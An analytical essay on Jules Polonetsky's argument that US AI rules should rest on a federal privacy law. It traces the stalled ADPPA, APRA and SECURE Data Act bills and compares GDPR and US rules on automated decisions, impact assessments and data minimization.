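# Jules Polonetsky's case for building AI regulation on privacy law

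## Jules Polonetsky, the Future of Privacy Forum and US privacy law

Jules Polonetsky is an American lawyer and the chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit research group that works on data protection and, increasingly, on artificial intelligence. He argues that the law on personal data already governs much of what people fear from AI, and that the United States should therefore pass a general privacy law first and build its AI rules on it. *The Future of Privacy in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2024), a podcast interview with Polonetsky and an FPF colleague, contains an extended version of the argument. But the United States does not yet have a general privacy law to build on. Congress has taken up three major privacy bills since 2022 and passed none of them.

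### From the legislature to the privacy office

Polonetsky has worked for regulators and for the companies they regulate. According to *Jules Polonetsky*, a profile by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, he was a legislative aide to then-Congressman Charles Schumer in 1992 and 1993, served in the New York State Assembly from 1994 to 1997, and became New York City's consumer affairs commissioner, the city's chief enforcer of consumer law, in January 1998. In March 2000 he moved to DoubleClick, an internet advertising company, where he became chief privacy officer, the executive responsible for how a company handles personal data. He later held the same post at AOL.

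In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, his written evidence to a Senate committee, Polonetsky (2019) described himself as one of the first people in the country to hold such a job. He told the senators that eight years in those roles had taught him that compliance takes "people, systems, and tools". Someone with that experience might well prefer that companies extend their existing compliance programs for personal data to AI rather than build separate ones.

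### What FPF does and who pays for it

Day to day, FPF works more like a research service than a campaign. Its staff track legislation, explain new laws to corporate privacy officers, schools and regulators, and bring academic papers to the attention of congressional staff. They also negotiate voluntary codes. By the time of the 2024 interview, almost 500 companies had signed FPF's pledge on student data, and FPF had recently agreed with LinkedIn, ADP, Indeed and Workday on rules for AI in hiring. That year it opened a Center for AI under Anne Flanagan, who joined Polonetsky in the interview.

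Polonetsky told Hendrix that "we don't lobby". He said that when a policymaker takes an interest in AI regulation, FPF explains how Europe or Korea went about it and what people there like and dislike. FPF does take part in policy debates, however. Polonetsky opened the 2019 testimony by urging Congress to pass a comprehensive law, and FPF had drafted model statutory language for one. His official FPF biography credits him with helping to draft data protection legislation, and he acknowledged in the interview that FPF will testify and has "an occasional point of view". His claim makes most sense if it means only that FPF does not press legislators for votes on its members' behalf.

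Companies, foundations and some public grants fund the Future of Privacy Forum. In 2019 Polonetsky said it had more than 150 corporate supporters. In 2024 he said that its information service for privacy professionals, including law firms, "pays the bills", while foundations support larger projects such as its work with schools. He also said the National Science Foundation had funded work on privacy-enhancing technologies.

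Hendrix asked how FPF manages the tension between the corporate interests that provide so much of its funding and everyone else it claims to bring together. Companies that AI rules would bind help fund FPF, while Polonetsky, its chief executive, advises legislators on the order in which to write those rules. Polonetsky answered mostly by describing FPF's structure. The board of directors, which can hire and fire him, includes no donors or corporations. It is a mix of academics, people from civil society and former chief privacy officers who "are not employed by anybody". FPF tells its corporate members that it is not their trade group, and its staff disagree with one another and with him.

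The published membership supports much of this. In November 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Board of Directors* page listed Anita Allen, a professor of law and philosophy, and Olivier Sylvain, an academic who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission. But the board president was Alan Raul, who, according to Polonetsky, "represents companies". FPF has since added four directors, all of whom had held senior corporate posts, although one, Nuala O'Connor, had also led the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. FPF's announcement listed another of the four, Anne Bradley, as a serving executive at Luminos.ai, so the description of directors whom nobody employs was no longer accurate, though the rule against donors could still hold.

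A rule about donors on the board also determines only who can dismiss the chief executive. Members who dislike FPF's work can still stop paying, which is a more ordinary pressure on a membership body. None of this is evidence against the argument for putting privacy law first, but it is a reason to check that argument against sources that FPF's members do not fund.

### What data protection law is

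Data protection law, which Americans usually call privacy law, governs how organizations collect, use, share and keep personal data, meaning information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable person. An organization may break the law even if it reveals nothing to anyone. For example, a shop might collect an address to deliver a parcel and then use it to judge the customer's creditworthiness, a purpose the customer never agreed to.

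The ideas originated in the United States, as Polonetsky told the Senate. In 1972 the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare set up a committee on automated data systems, whose report proposed a code of Fair Information Practices. Under the code, for example, people should be able to find out what records an organization holds on them and correct any errors. The code later shaped privacy laws around the world, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's comprehensive law, in effect since 2018.

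The definition of personal data determines what such a law covers, and Polonetsky called it the most important decision facing the drafters. A definition that is too broad forces them to write many exceptions for routine uses such as fraud detection, while one that is too narrow leaves risky uses unregulated. In the testimony, he proposed a scale instead of a simple line between personal and anonymous data. It runs from data explicitly tied to a known person, to data that someone could practicably tie to a person, to pseudonymous data, which needs separately stored information to make the link, and finally to deidentified data, where the risk of tracing anyone is very small. Duties would lighten as data became harder to link to a person. For instance, a right to see one's own record means little once the company cannot tell which record is whose.

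The GDPR applies across the economy. An organization needs a legal ground, such as consent or the performance of a contract, to handle personal data, and independent authorities in each member state enforce the rules. The United States has no equivalent. Federal law protects certain kinds of records when certain organizations hold them. A hospital's health records fall under strict rules, while similar data in a fitness app mostly does not. Federal law also protects a school's student records, but an educational app with no tie to the school can hold much the same information without that protection.

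The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, supplements the sectoral laws with a general power to act against "deceptive or unfair" business practices. A company that breaks the promises in its own privacy policy is a typical target. This power gives the agency some authority over nearly every business, but it does not set out in advance what data a company may collect.

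States have filled much of the gap. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, a Brookings Institution commentary, uses an analysis by Jordan Francis of FPF to show that most of the state laws are alike. Apart from California's, they follow a template from a bill that failed in Washington State. Virginia enacted a version in 2021, and other states copied the form. By June 2026, 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws. Their similarity somewhat weakens the complaint, which Polonetsky made in 2019 and business groups still make, that companies face a conflicting patchwork. But the laws are diverging again. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, lists amendments in Virginia, Maryland, Connecticut, New Hampshire and Delaware on matters such as precise location, facial recognition and children's data, along with a more expansive Vermont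 law due to take effect in 2028.

### Three federal bills

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) of 2022 came closest to passing. The senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's commerce committee began negotiating, and three of the four agreed on a text. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, did not join them. On July 20, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. According to Kerry, Speaker Nancy Pelosi sided with California leaders who objected that the bill would displace parts of their state's law, and declined to bring it to the floor.

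The ADPPA drew much of its support from a civil rights provision that explicitly banned discrimination in the use of personal data. The provision helped bring together 48 advocacy groups, which called on Pelosi to hold a vote. The ADPPA's successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) of 2024, started with a similar provision. Cantwell had by then agreed to a joint text with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee, and a subcommittee approved it in May. Some Republicans objected to the civil rights language, McMorris Rodgers removed it, and many of the advocacy groups withdrew their support. The committee never held the vote it had scheduled for June 27, 2024.

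Polonetsky spoke to Hendrix shortly afterwards and was surprisingly cheerful. He said the civil rights language was "unfortunately out" but hoped it would return. He pointed out that the GDPR had taken seven years, and he saw staff revising the text from one Congress to the next as a sign that "we're on our way".

In February 2025 the committee's new chairman, Brett Guthrie, set up a Republican-only working group, which wrote a new bill, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), instead of continuing with that text. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act analysis of the new federal privacy bill*, date its introduction to April 22, 2026, but the congressional record has April 21. The bill would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising, and it would require consent for sensitive data. Kerry judged the draft to be near the lowest common denominator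 of the state laws. The bill replaces the ADPPA's civil rights provision with narrower bans. One of them covers discrimination that federal civil rights law already forbids, and the FTC could not enforce that ban.

In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the bill, telling the House that it achieves the single national framework the Chamber of Commerce has sought for over a decade. Polonetsky had also asked for uniform national protection in 2019, so he and organized business agree on that point. But the civil rights protections he said he wanted went further than the bill, which is some evidence, if only on one issue, that FPF's funders do not dictate his views.

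Matthew Reisman, FPF's vice president for US policy, gave the organization's response, which neither endorsed nor opposed the bill. In *FPF on the Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement*, he called a federal privacy law "an essential foundation" for AI governance and asked how far a national baseline should incorporate the newer state protections for health data, minors and location.

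### Why preemption and private lawsuits block agreement

Two disputes have persisted through every draft. The first is over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can write a privacy law as a floor, which states may build on, or as a ceiling, which they may not exceed. Businesses want a ceiling because a floor would leave them subject to state laws as well as the federal one. Supporters also argue that a ceiling would be fairer. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chaired the June 2026 hearing on the SECURE Data Act, complained that an American's protection currently "depends entirely on which state they're in".

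Opponents answer that a ceiling takes away rights people already have. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the same hearing that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of sensitive information and end Californians' ability to delete their data from every data broker in one step. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports that Hawaii's consumer protection office objected that the state could no longer pass stronger laws as new technologies raised new risks. This last objection may be the most serious for anyone who wants to build AI rules on privacy law, because states have done most of that work so far.

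The other dispute concerns the private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation. Consumer advocates want it because public agencies can pursue only a fraction of violations. Businesses fear class actions that seek enormous damages for a technical violation affecting millions of users, whether or not anyone was harmed. The ADPPA and APRA would have allowed private suits within limits. Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed even the limited version in APRA. The SECURE Data Act has no private right of action and leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

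The disputes are hard to settle because each side will concede on one only if it gets what it wants on the other. Kerry has long argued that a federal law needs a bargain in which Democrats and consumer groups accept broad preemption in return for strong protections and some way for injured people to seek redress. The ADPPA was roughly that bargain. The SECURE Data Act includes the preemption but little of what Democrats and consumer groups would get in return.

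Delay also makes the trade harder to negotiate. In 2022 the main resistance to preemption came from California. Now about twenty other states also have laws to defend, and their officials will ask for a federal law at least as strong. Polonetsky warned the Senate of this in 2019, when he spoke of a "shrinking window" and predicted that state action would reduce the impact of any later federal law.

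The EU, the source of Polonetsky's preferred model of a comprehensive law, did not first have to resolve the American disputes over state authority and private lawsuits. Flanagan pointed out in the 2024 interview that EU countries had already ceded authority over data protection to the Union, and that Europeans look to regulators to enforce the law and make little use of private suits.

### The SECURE Data Act in December 2026

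H.R. 8413 has not advanced since its June hearing. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists eleven sponsors, all Republican, and no formal action since the bill was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. By early December neither committee had voted on it. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small". The bill lapses when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

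A narrower bill on children's online safety has done better. Guthrie and Pallone agreed on a version that includes privacy protections for older teenagers and a national registry of data brokers, and that preempts fewer state laws than an earlier draft. Their agreement suggests that the two parties can settle preemption when less is at stake. The House passed the bill in June, but the Senate had not taken it up by September 1, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

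Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Pallone, who helped negotiate the ADPPA, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce. In *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, Bracy (2026) lists federal privacy legislation among the committee's possible priorities for 2027. But a bill closer to the ADPPA would still need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature. In *Democrats win Congress*, Rijo (2026) expects the state laws to survive and probably multiply, with no federal regime to replace them for at least two years.

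## The argument for privacy law first, and how it changed after ChatGPT

Polonetsky makes three distinct claims. The broadest is that existing law, especially data protection law, already covers much of what people want AI regulation to do. He also argues that Congress should pass a privacy law before it passes an AI law. Finally, he thinks that when an AI system uses personal data, legislators should add the new rules to privacy law instead of writing a separate statute.

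Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a person who thinks existing law covers most AI harms might conclude that Congress doesn't need to pass anything. The European Union passed its privacy law years before its AI law, the order Polonetsky recommends, but he still objects to how it drafted the AI law.

### Algorithms before ChatGPT

When Polonetsky testified to the Senate in May 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, algorithms were already part of his case for a privacy law. He told the senators that the public increasingly understood how data-driven systems can reinforce discrimination, even when nobody intends it. But he also said the law should support the use of data for machine learning when companies do it responsibly, because these systems typically need large and representative data sets to be accurate and avoid bias.

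He proposed ethics boards for corporate data, similar to the boards that vet federally funded research on human subjects, to decide what counts as responsible. For automated decisions, he suggested that Congress could offer a safe harbor or another incentive to companies that document their risk assessments, instead of imposing a mandate. He also thought that existing sectoral laws, including those against discrimination, might be well suited to dealing with these decisions.

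In his 2019 testimony, Polonetsky made the claim about existing law, but he did not argue that privacy law should come before a separate AI statute, which he did not discuss. He recommended that Congress use the GDPR as a reference but listed areas where American law might diverge from it. He included data minimization, the rule that organizations may use only the personal data they need, because it might affect AI. Several people who later agreed with him that privacy law should come first did so largely because they wanted that rule to apply to AI.

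### From Schumer's AI effort to the 2025 article

Around the end of April 2023, Polonetsky appeared on a podcast produced by Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy. The ADPPA had stalled, and Chuck Schumer, his former boss and by then the Senate majority leader, had announced an effort to regulate AI. Polonetsky called this effort "the best shot we now have at getting a privacy law". He reasoned that much of any AI bill would have to be data protection rules, so Schumer's backing might revive the privacy bill as well. He thought the ADPPA still needed a lot of work, and he hoped for a chance to improve its language. He described data protection as a good tool "for some, maybe not all" of the rights people now cared about.

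He was firmer about companies, arguing that a developer could not build a technology that does not fit the law and then plead that compliance was impossible. Privacy staff had struggled to convince businesses that their own customer data could produce biased results, but he thought ChatGPT had made this easier because anyone could now see the problem by trying a chatbot.

On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included a call for bipartisan privacy legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Statement on Biden-Harris AI Executive Order* (2023) described such legislation as "the most important precursor for protections for AI that impact vulnerable populations". The claim is limited to AI that affects vulnerable people. The statement is unsigned, so it is evidence of FPF's position more than of Polonetsky's.

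Polonetsky made this argument most fully in the July 2024 interview with Hendrix. He recalled that DoubleClick's ads had optimized themselves based on who clicked on them, and that nobody called this AI. He said that discrimination and scraping, the bulk copying of web pages that supplies much of the training data for generative AI, had both "been part of data protection law for a very long time". He argued that Congress has to decide whether a company may collect the data without consent at all before it can decide what scraping means for AI. "I need the data protection regulation first", he said, and he would then build on it.

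In April 2023, Polonetsky hoped that AI legislation would bring a privacy law along with it, but in 2024 he wanted AI legislation to build on a privacy law that Congress had yet to pass. The two positions are compatible, since a single bill could cover both privacy and AI, but the later one gives Congress a reason to delay AI legislation.

Polonetsky (2025) returned to the subject that January in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation*. He wrote that "the US needs a federal approach to AI", with strong protections against the most important risks, and did not mention a federal privacy law. The omission does not show that he had retracted his earlier position, because the article is a short piece about state AI bills and does not argue against passing a privacy law first.

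### How much existing law covers

The two premises of the claim about existing law are that most of the harms people fear from AI come from what organizations do with personal data, and that the law applies to that conduct whatever technology an organization uses.

*More Speed, Less Haste* (McDougall, 2023) defends both. McDougall is a senior fellow at FPF and a former deputy commissioner at the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. The article concerns British law, but one of its best examples comes from Idaho, which cut some people's Medicaid assistance and refused to explain why, claiming that the software it used contained trade secrets. After the American Civil Liberties Union won in court, it found that the software was a badly built Excel spreadsheet that relied on incomplete data. Idaho's lawyers could probably have argued that a spreadsheet is not AI, so a statute limited to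 AI might not have protected those patients.

Privacy law has also applied directly to AI in some cases. Kak and Myers West, in *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, their 2023 testimony for the research group AI Now, cite Italy's regulator, which blocked ChatGPT until OpenAI offered more transparency and let users keep their conversations out of training. They also cite an Illinois biometric data law that led to a settlement barring Clearview AI from selling most private businesses access to its database of faces, which the company had built from online photographs. TechFreedom's *TF Public Comment on Privacy Working Group Request for Information* (2025) quotes an observation by the House Republicans who later wrote the SECURE Data Act that most state privacy laws regulate AI through requirements on automated decisions.

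The claim is weaker in the United States than in Europe. Kak and Myers West used the Italian case to argue that American agencies, without a comparable law, could not respond as quickly. There is also some tension in Polonetsky's argument, because the more existing law covers, the less urgently Congress needs to pass a new one. He can reply that he is counting the laws of other countries and of the states, which leaves many Americans with little protection. That reply seems logically sound to me, but it means the claim is least true where he most wants federal action.

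Newer AI systems put more strain on the second premise. Privacy laws rely heavily on notices that tell people what data a company will collect. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, points out that AI can infer facts that no notice disclosed, including sensitive facts derived from ordinary data. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, are more optimistic and write that regulators apply familiar privacy principles to AI. But they add that a system acting on a user's behalf may take more data than its task requires and move it elsewhere before the user understands what happened. Privacy law still covers such a system but is harder to apply to it.

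### The GDPR and the AI Act

Polonetsky cites the EU's AI Act of 2024 as an example of how not to draft AI rules. The GDPR already had provisions on automated decisions, and he told Hendrix he had hoped the EU would amend it wherever AI involved personal data. Instead the EU wrote "a kind of parallel regulation". The AI Act repeatedly defers to the GDPR, but Polonetsky said data protection regulators did not understand where they fitted in. In some countries the same authority will enforce both laws, while in others a company may answer to two authorities for a single hiring system. He said it would be a tragedy if Europeans needed years of court decisions to learn how the laws fit together.

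In the same interview, Anne Flanagan of FPF explained why the EU had taken this route. She said the AI Act rests on product liability and takes the rights to privacy and data protection as given. McDougall's term, product safety, is more accurate, because the act mainly sets conditions systems must meet and does not provide compensation for people they injure. McDougall says, roughly, that the AI Act focuses on the maker of an algorithm, while the GDPR focuses on whoever decides what to do with the data.

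This difference is a problem for Polonetsky's view on drafting. Suppose a bank buys a model to assess loan applications. The bank controls the applicants' data, but only the developer can redesign the model, and the developer may hold none of that data. An amended GDPR would have covered the bank more easily than the developer, so the EU probably couldn't have avoided some separate law for developers. Polonetsky's complaint is much stronger about the bank's duties, which the EU could have set out in one place. McDougall prefers the GDPR's approach for models that pass between many parties, but expects the law eventually to put duties on both developers and users.

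In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending both the GDPR and the AI Act in its Digital Omnibus package. One change to the GDPR would confirm that developers may rely on their legitimate interests, instead of consent, to train AI on personal data. The Commission accepted that the two laws needed adjusting to each other, as Polonetsky had said. But when legislators amend a privacy law to add rules for AI, they can also loosen it.

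In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal action against state AI laws that the administration considers excessive. Tatiana Rice and Justine Gluck note in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Five Big Questions (and Zero Predictions) for the U.S. Privacy and AI* (2025) that it is unclear what counts as an AI law. Privacy statutes' provisions on automated decisions, or on the use of personal data for training, might qualify. If states put their AI rules inside their privacy laws, as Polonetsky's approach implies, a federal challenge to the AI rules is also a challenge to the privacy laws. By contrast, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress in 2025 to deal with state AI laws separately from baseline privacy legislation.

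### Does a privacy law have to come first?

Polonetsky's argument for passing privacy law first is strongest for scraping. If Congress barred AI developers from copying personal profiles without consent but did not address search engines, it would have written a privacy rule for one industry and would have to revisit it when it passed a general law.

Many AI rules do not depend on a general privacy law in this way. In 2025 New York and Maine both enacted laws on AI chatbots, although neither had a comprehensive privacy law. New York's law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain safety protocols and to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Legislators can write such a rule without deciding who may collect what data. The same is true of much of the California bill on AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks that the governor vetoed in 2024. In the Hendrix interview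 Polonetsky said, "I don't see how you do AI regulation without having data protection regulation". That goes too far as a statement about all AI regulation, and FPF's narrower wording of October 2023 is easier to defend.

Many people in Washington shared his view in 2023. *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation* (2023), a Roll Call article republished by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, quotes Cathy McMorris Rodgers calling privacy protections "the foundation for any AI efforts". At a House hearing that October, Frank Pallone said that "the bedrock of any AI regulation must be privacy legislation" (IAPP, 2023). Lewis (2023), president of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told senators that a comprehensive privacy law should be the first step.

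They differed on whether Congress would also need an AI law. Amba Kak told the House hearing that the ADPPA's protections, together with existing powers, could serve as an adequate baseline without a stand-alone AI law. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chair, also wanted the privacy law first, but said Congress would still need a comprehensive AI law. People who agreed on passing a privacy law first could also disagree about its contents. Pallone, Kak and Lewis all wanted strong data minimization, the area in which Polonetsky had suggested that the United States might depart from the GDPR.

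According to the R Street Institute's *R Street panelists say enacting a federal privacy law is key piece*, Schumer said in September 2023 that a privacy law did not have to come before AI legislation, and that AI bills in different policy areas would include privacy provisions. This account is second-hand, and Lewis told Schumer in written testimony that the senator himself had called for a privacy law as a first step. But Lewis cited the Roll Call article, which mentions Schumer only as the organizer of a meeting of AI executives. Schumer may in any case have supported a privacy law without wanting other bills to wait for it.

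One practical argument for Schumer's approach was that different congressional committees have authority over different AI questions, as Zweifel-Keegan observed in *A View from DC* in June 2023. That week, a Judiciary subcommittee had held a hearing on AI and patents, a subject that did not obviously need to wait for a privacy bill. The danger was that AI legislation would leave out privacy altogether. Just Security's *To Legislate on AI, Schumer Should Start with the Basics* criticized Schumer's framework for not even including the word "privacy".

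### What the states did while Congress waited

Congress passed neither a comprehensive privacy law nor a comprehensive AI law. Schumer's approach did not produce a general AI statute either, so it is hard to blame the delay on the people who wanted privacy law first. The lack of a federal law mainly hurt people in states that had not passed their own.

Eleven states had privacy laws when Roll Call reported on the debate in September 2023, and the number has since doubled. Some of these states, like the EU, later adopted AI rules outside their privacy laws. Colorado already had a privacy law when it enacted its AI Act in 2024. Connecticut, which also had one, enacted new privacy and AI laws in 2026, as Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported.

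In 2023 several state lawmakers asked FPF to arrange discussions between them and experts from industry, civil society and academia. The resulting Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had drawn participants from more than 45 states by January 2025. Polonetsky wrote that FPF does not press the group to adopt any approach or draft bills for it. A convener can still influence legislation by choosing the experts and topics. Many of the lawmakers thought a federal standard would be best but felt they could not wait for one. At most 20 states then had comprehensive privacy laws, so more than half of the states in the group lacked the foundation that Polonetsky had recommended to Congress six months earlier.

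In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. State privacy agencies objected in a joint letter because the ban would also have covered laws on automated decisions (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, cosponsored a five-year compromise and then turned against it. She explained that Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws such as "an online privacy framework" (Center for American Progress, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Blackburn's version of privacy first has a clear advantage over one that delays AI rules, because people keep their state protections while Congress decides.

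It also matters which privacy law Congress passes. Fitzgerald (2026), testifying for the advocacy group EPIC, agreed that the country needs a strong federal law but told the House that the SECURE Data Act would impose a national ceiling weaker than the weakest state law. In 2019 Polonetsky supported displacing general state privacy laws, provided the federal law at least matched the core protections of California's. If Fitzgerald is right, the SECURE Data Act does not meet that condition, and AI rules built on it would start with weaker privacy protections than many states already have.

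## Three tools of privacy law applied to AI

Polonetsky bases his claim that privacy law already regulates AI on particular provisions, including the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. Privacy laws also limit how much data companies may use and require them to assess risky uses in advance. But the wording varies so much that a company could have substantial duties to a person under one law and none under another. The GDPR and California's rules are in force, while the ADPPA and the SECURE Data Act are bills that show what Congress has been willing to consider.

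### Rights over automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a specific law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, explain their view and contest the result. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, regulators interpret the article as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody objects.

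The word "solely" excludes decisions in which a person takes a real part. If a loan officer reads the software's recommendation, weighs it against other information and is free to reject it, Article 22 does not apply. But a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee just click "approve". Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna explain in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR* (2022) that courts and regulators ask whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and also examine reporting lines, internal procedures and staff training.

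Both authors work for FPF, and their slides summarize the study that Polonetsky cited in the 2024 interview. He said the team had looked at "all the court cases", but the study covers only 19 court rulings among its more than 70 publicly available cases and documents. The other 50 or more are decisions, opinions and guidelines from regulators. The material comes from 18 European Economic Area countries, the United Kingdom and the supervisor of the EU's own institutions.

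The study found that the threshold for Article 22 is high but that courts and regulators have often found decisions that meet it, and that the rest of the GDPR protects people when a decision does not meet it. Italy's regulator, for example, faulted the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for failing to verify the accuracy of their software's decisions about riders. Hungary's regulator fined a bank about €650,000 over software that analyzed customers' emotions, even though it concluded that the software made no direct decisions about them. Companies and agencies sometimes won, as in Austria, where a public body could justify scoring job seekers' chances of employment as part of its public tasks.

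This collection of published cases is good evidence for Polonetsky's claim that data protection law can apply to AI, but weaker evidence that the law protects most of the people who need it, because it leaves out everyone who never learned that software had rejected them.

Later rulings have extended the protection. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) says the EU's Court of Justice first considered Article 22 in March 2023, ten months after FPF released its study. That December the court held that a German credit bureau, SCHUFA, itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. In 2025 the court answered a question from Austria that the FPF study had listed as pending. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data, whereas Idaho's Medicaid patients had to sue for less. A company that claims trade secrecy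 must let a regulator or court weigh that claim.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) would have let people opt out of targeted advertising and transfers of their data to third parties, but not of automated decisions. Someone rejected by an algorithm could have asked the company to correct inaccurate data or complained of discrimination, but could not have demanded that a person review the case.

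California's rules are closer to Europe's. The state's privacy agency finalized rules on automated decision technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those on housing, jobs, loans, education and healthcare. A business must tell people before it uses the technology, explain on request how the technology reached a result, and let them opt out. It can often refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with authority to overturn the decision. Human review exempts a decision from the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the result.

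The SECURE Data Act would also create a narrow opt-out. The bill's text limits it to decisions made with "no human review, involvement, oversight, or intervention". That phrase doesn't require the review to be meaningful, so a company could argue that even a token check makes the opt-out unavailable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* adds that the bill doesn't give people the right to contest certain adverse decisions, as Minnesota and Connecticut law does.

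The bill also counts few decisions as significant. In the version published by the U.S. Congress, it covers only decisions to deny someone healthcare, a rental or lease of housing, or an employment opportunity. It would not cover a landlord's decision to demand a larger deposit because of a score. The bill narrows the list further by excluding most healthcare providers and defining a consumer as someone who is not acting in an employment context. That definition seems to leave few job applicants able to use the opt-out, so housing is the main case.

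### Impact assessments

An opt-out helps only people who know about it and use it, whereas an impact assessment requires the company to study a system's risks and record what it has done to reduce them.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The article specifically includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out its safeguards. Unlike Article 22, Article 35 can apply even when the decision is not solely automated. The company normally keeps the assessment and has to consult the regulator only if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards.

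Section 207 of the ADPPA set out two duties for "covered algorithms". The definition included software that "facilitates human decision-making", so adding a human reviewer would not have removed either duty.

The heavier duty, an annual impact assessment, applied to "large data holders" whose algorithms posed a consequential risk of harm. These were organizations with at least $250 million in annual revenue that handled data on more than 5 million people or devices and sensitive data on more than 200,000. The company had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, training data and outputs, judge whether its use was necessary and proportionate, and explain how the company would reduce possible harms. The bill listed harms to minors; effects on access to housing, education, jobs, healthcare, insurance and credit; and unequal effects by race, sex, disability and other characteristics, including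 political party registration.

A design evaluation was less demanding. Anyone who knowingly developed an algorithm for consequential decisions had to examine its design, structure and inputs before deploying it, to reduce the same harms. Companies had to submit both documents to the Federal Trade Commission within 30 days of completing them, but could choose whether to publish a summary.

Kerry (2023), in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, supported these provisions but found faults in them. Only developers had to evaluate an algorithm's design, so a company that bought its software did not have to, no matter how serious the use. Kerry wanted to require any company that uses an algorithm to do this evaluation, and to test the algorithm's outputs before and after deployment. He also thought the word "facilitates" was too broad, and preferred a California proposal that covered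 algorithms acting as "a controlling factor" in a decision.

Kerry's narrower wording would have spared companies a lot of paperwork on trivial software, but it would also have given them a reason to understate how much their staff rely on a score. Since an assessment does not stop a company from using the system, the broader wording seems better, especially as the ADPPA let the FTC exempt low-risk algorithms by rule.

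California's new regulations require a business to conduct a risk assessment when it uses automated technology for a significant decision, sells personal data or processes sensitive data. The SECURE Data Act does not require risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that, among comprehensive state privacy laws, only those of Alabama, Iowa and Utah also lack this requirement, and that assessments are a core part of most industry best practices. If so, a federal requirement would add little cost for companies that already follow those practices and would mostly affect companies that don't.

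The SECURE Data Act offers an incentive somewhat like the one Polonetsky proposed in 2019, because companies that follow an approved code of conduct would be presumed to comply with the law. But a code only has to match the bill's requirements, so a company could gain the presumption without assessing any algorithms.

### Data minimization

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes of the processing. Most American drafts use similar words but differ on who decides the purpose.

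Under the SECURE Data Act, a company could collect the data reasonably necessary for each purpose "as disclosed to the consumer", and the company itself writes the disclosure. A music app that disclosed it would use location data to develop new services could then collect that data, even though it doesn't need it to play songs. The company would still need consent for a new purpose that was incompatible with the old one, which would prevent some abuses. Most state laws take this approach, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls "procedural".

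The ADPPA instead tied the limit to the service. Section 101 allowed a company to collect, use or transfer only data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product the person had requested, or to serve one of 17 listed purposes, such as preventing fraud or completing a transaction. The app could not have added a purpose by announcing it. But the list was fairly generous and included targeted advertising, subject to an opt-out and stricter rules for sensitive data.

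The GDPR falls between the two bills. It lets a company choose its purpose, but the purpose must be specific and legitimate, and the company needs a legal ground for pursuing it. California requires data use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Its regulations also make the consumer's reasonable expectations a factor.

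The two bills would treat AI training differently. The ADPPA would have let a company use data it already held to improve the product it had collected the data for. Training an unrelated general-purpose model on the same records does not obviously fit any of the purposes the bill listed. The SECURE Data Act would not restrict the use of personal data for internal research to develop or improve "a product, service, or technology". A company could rely on that exception to train almost any model it planned to sell.

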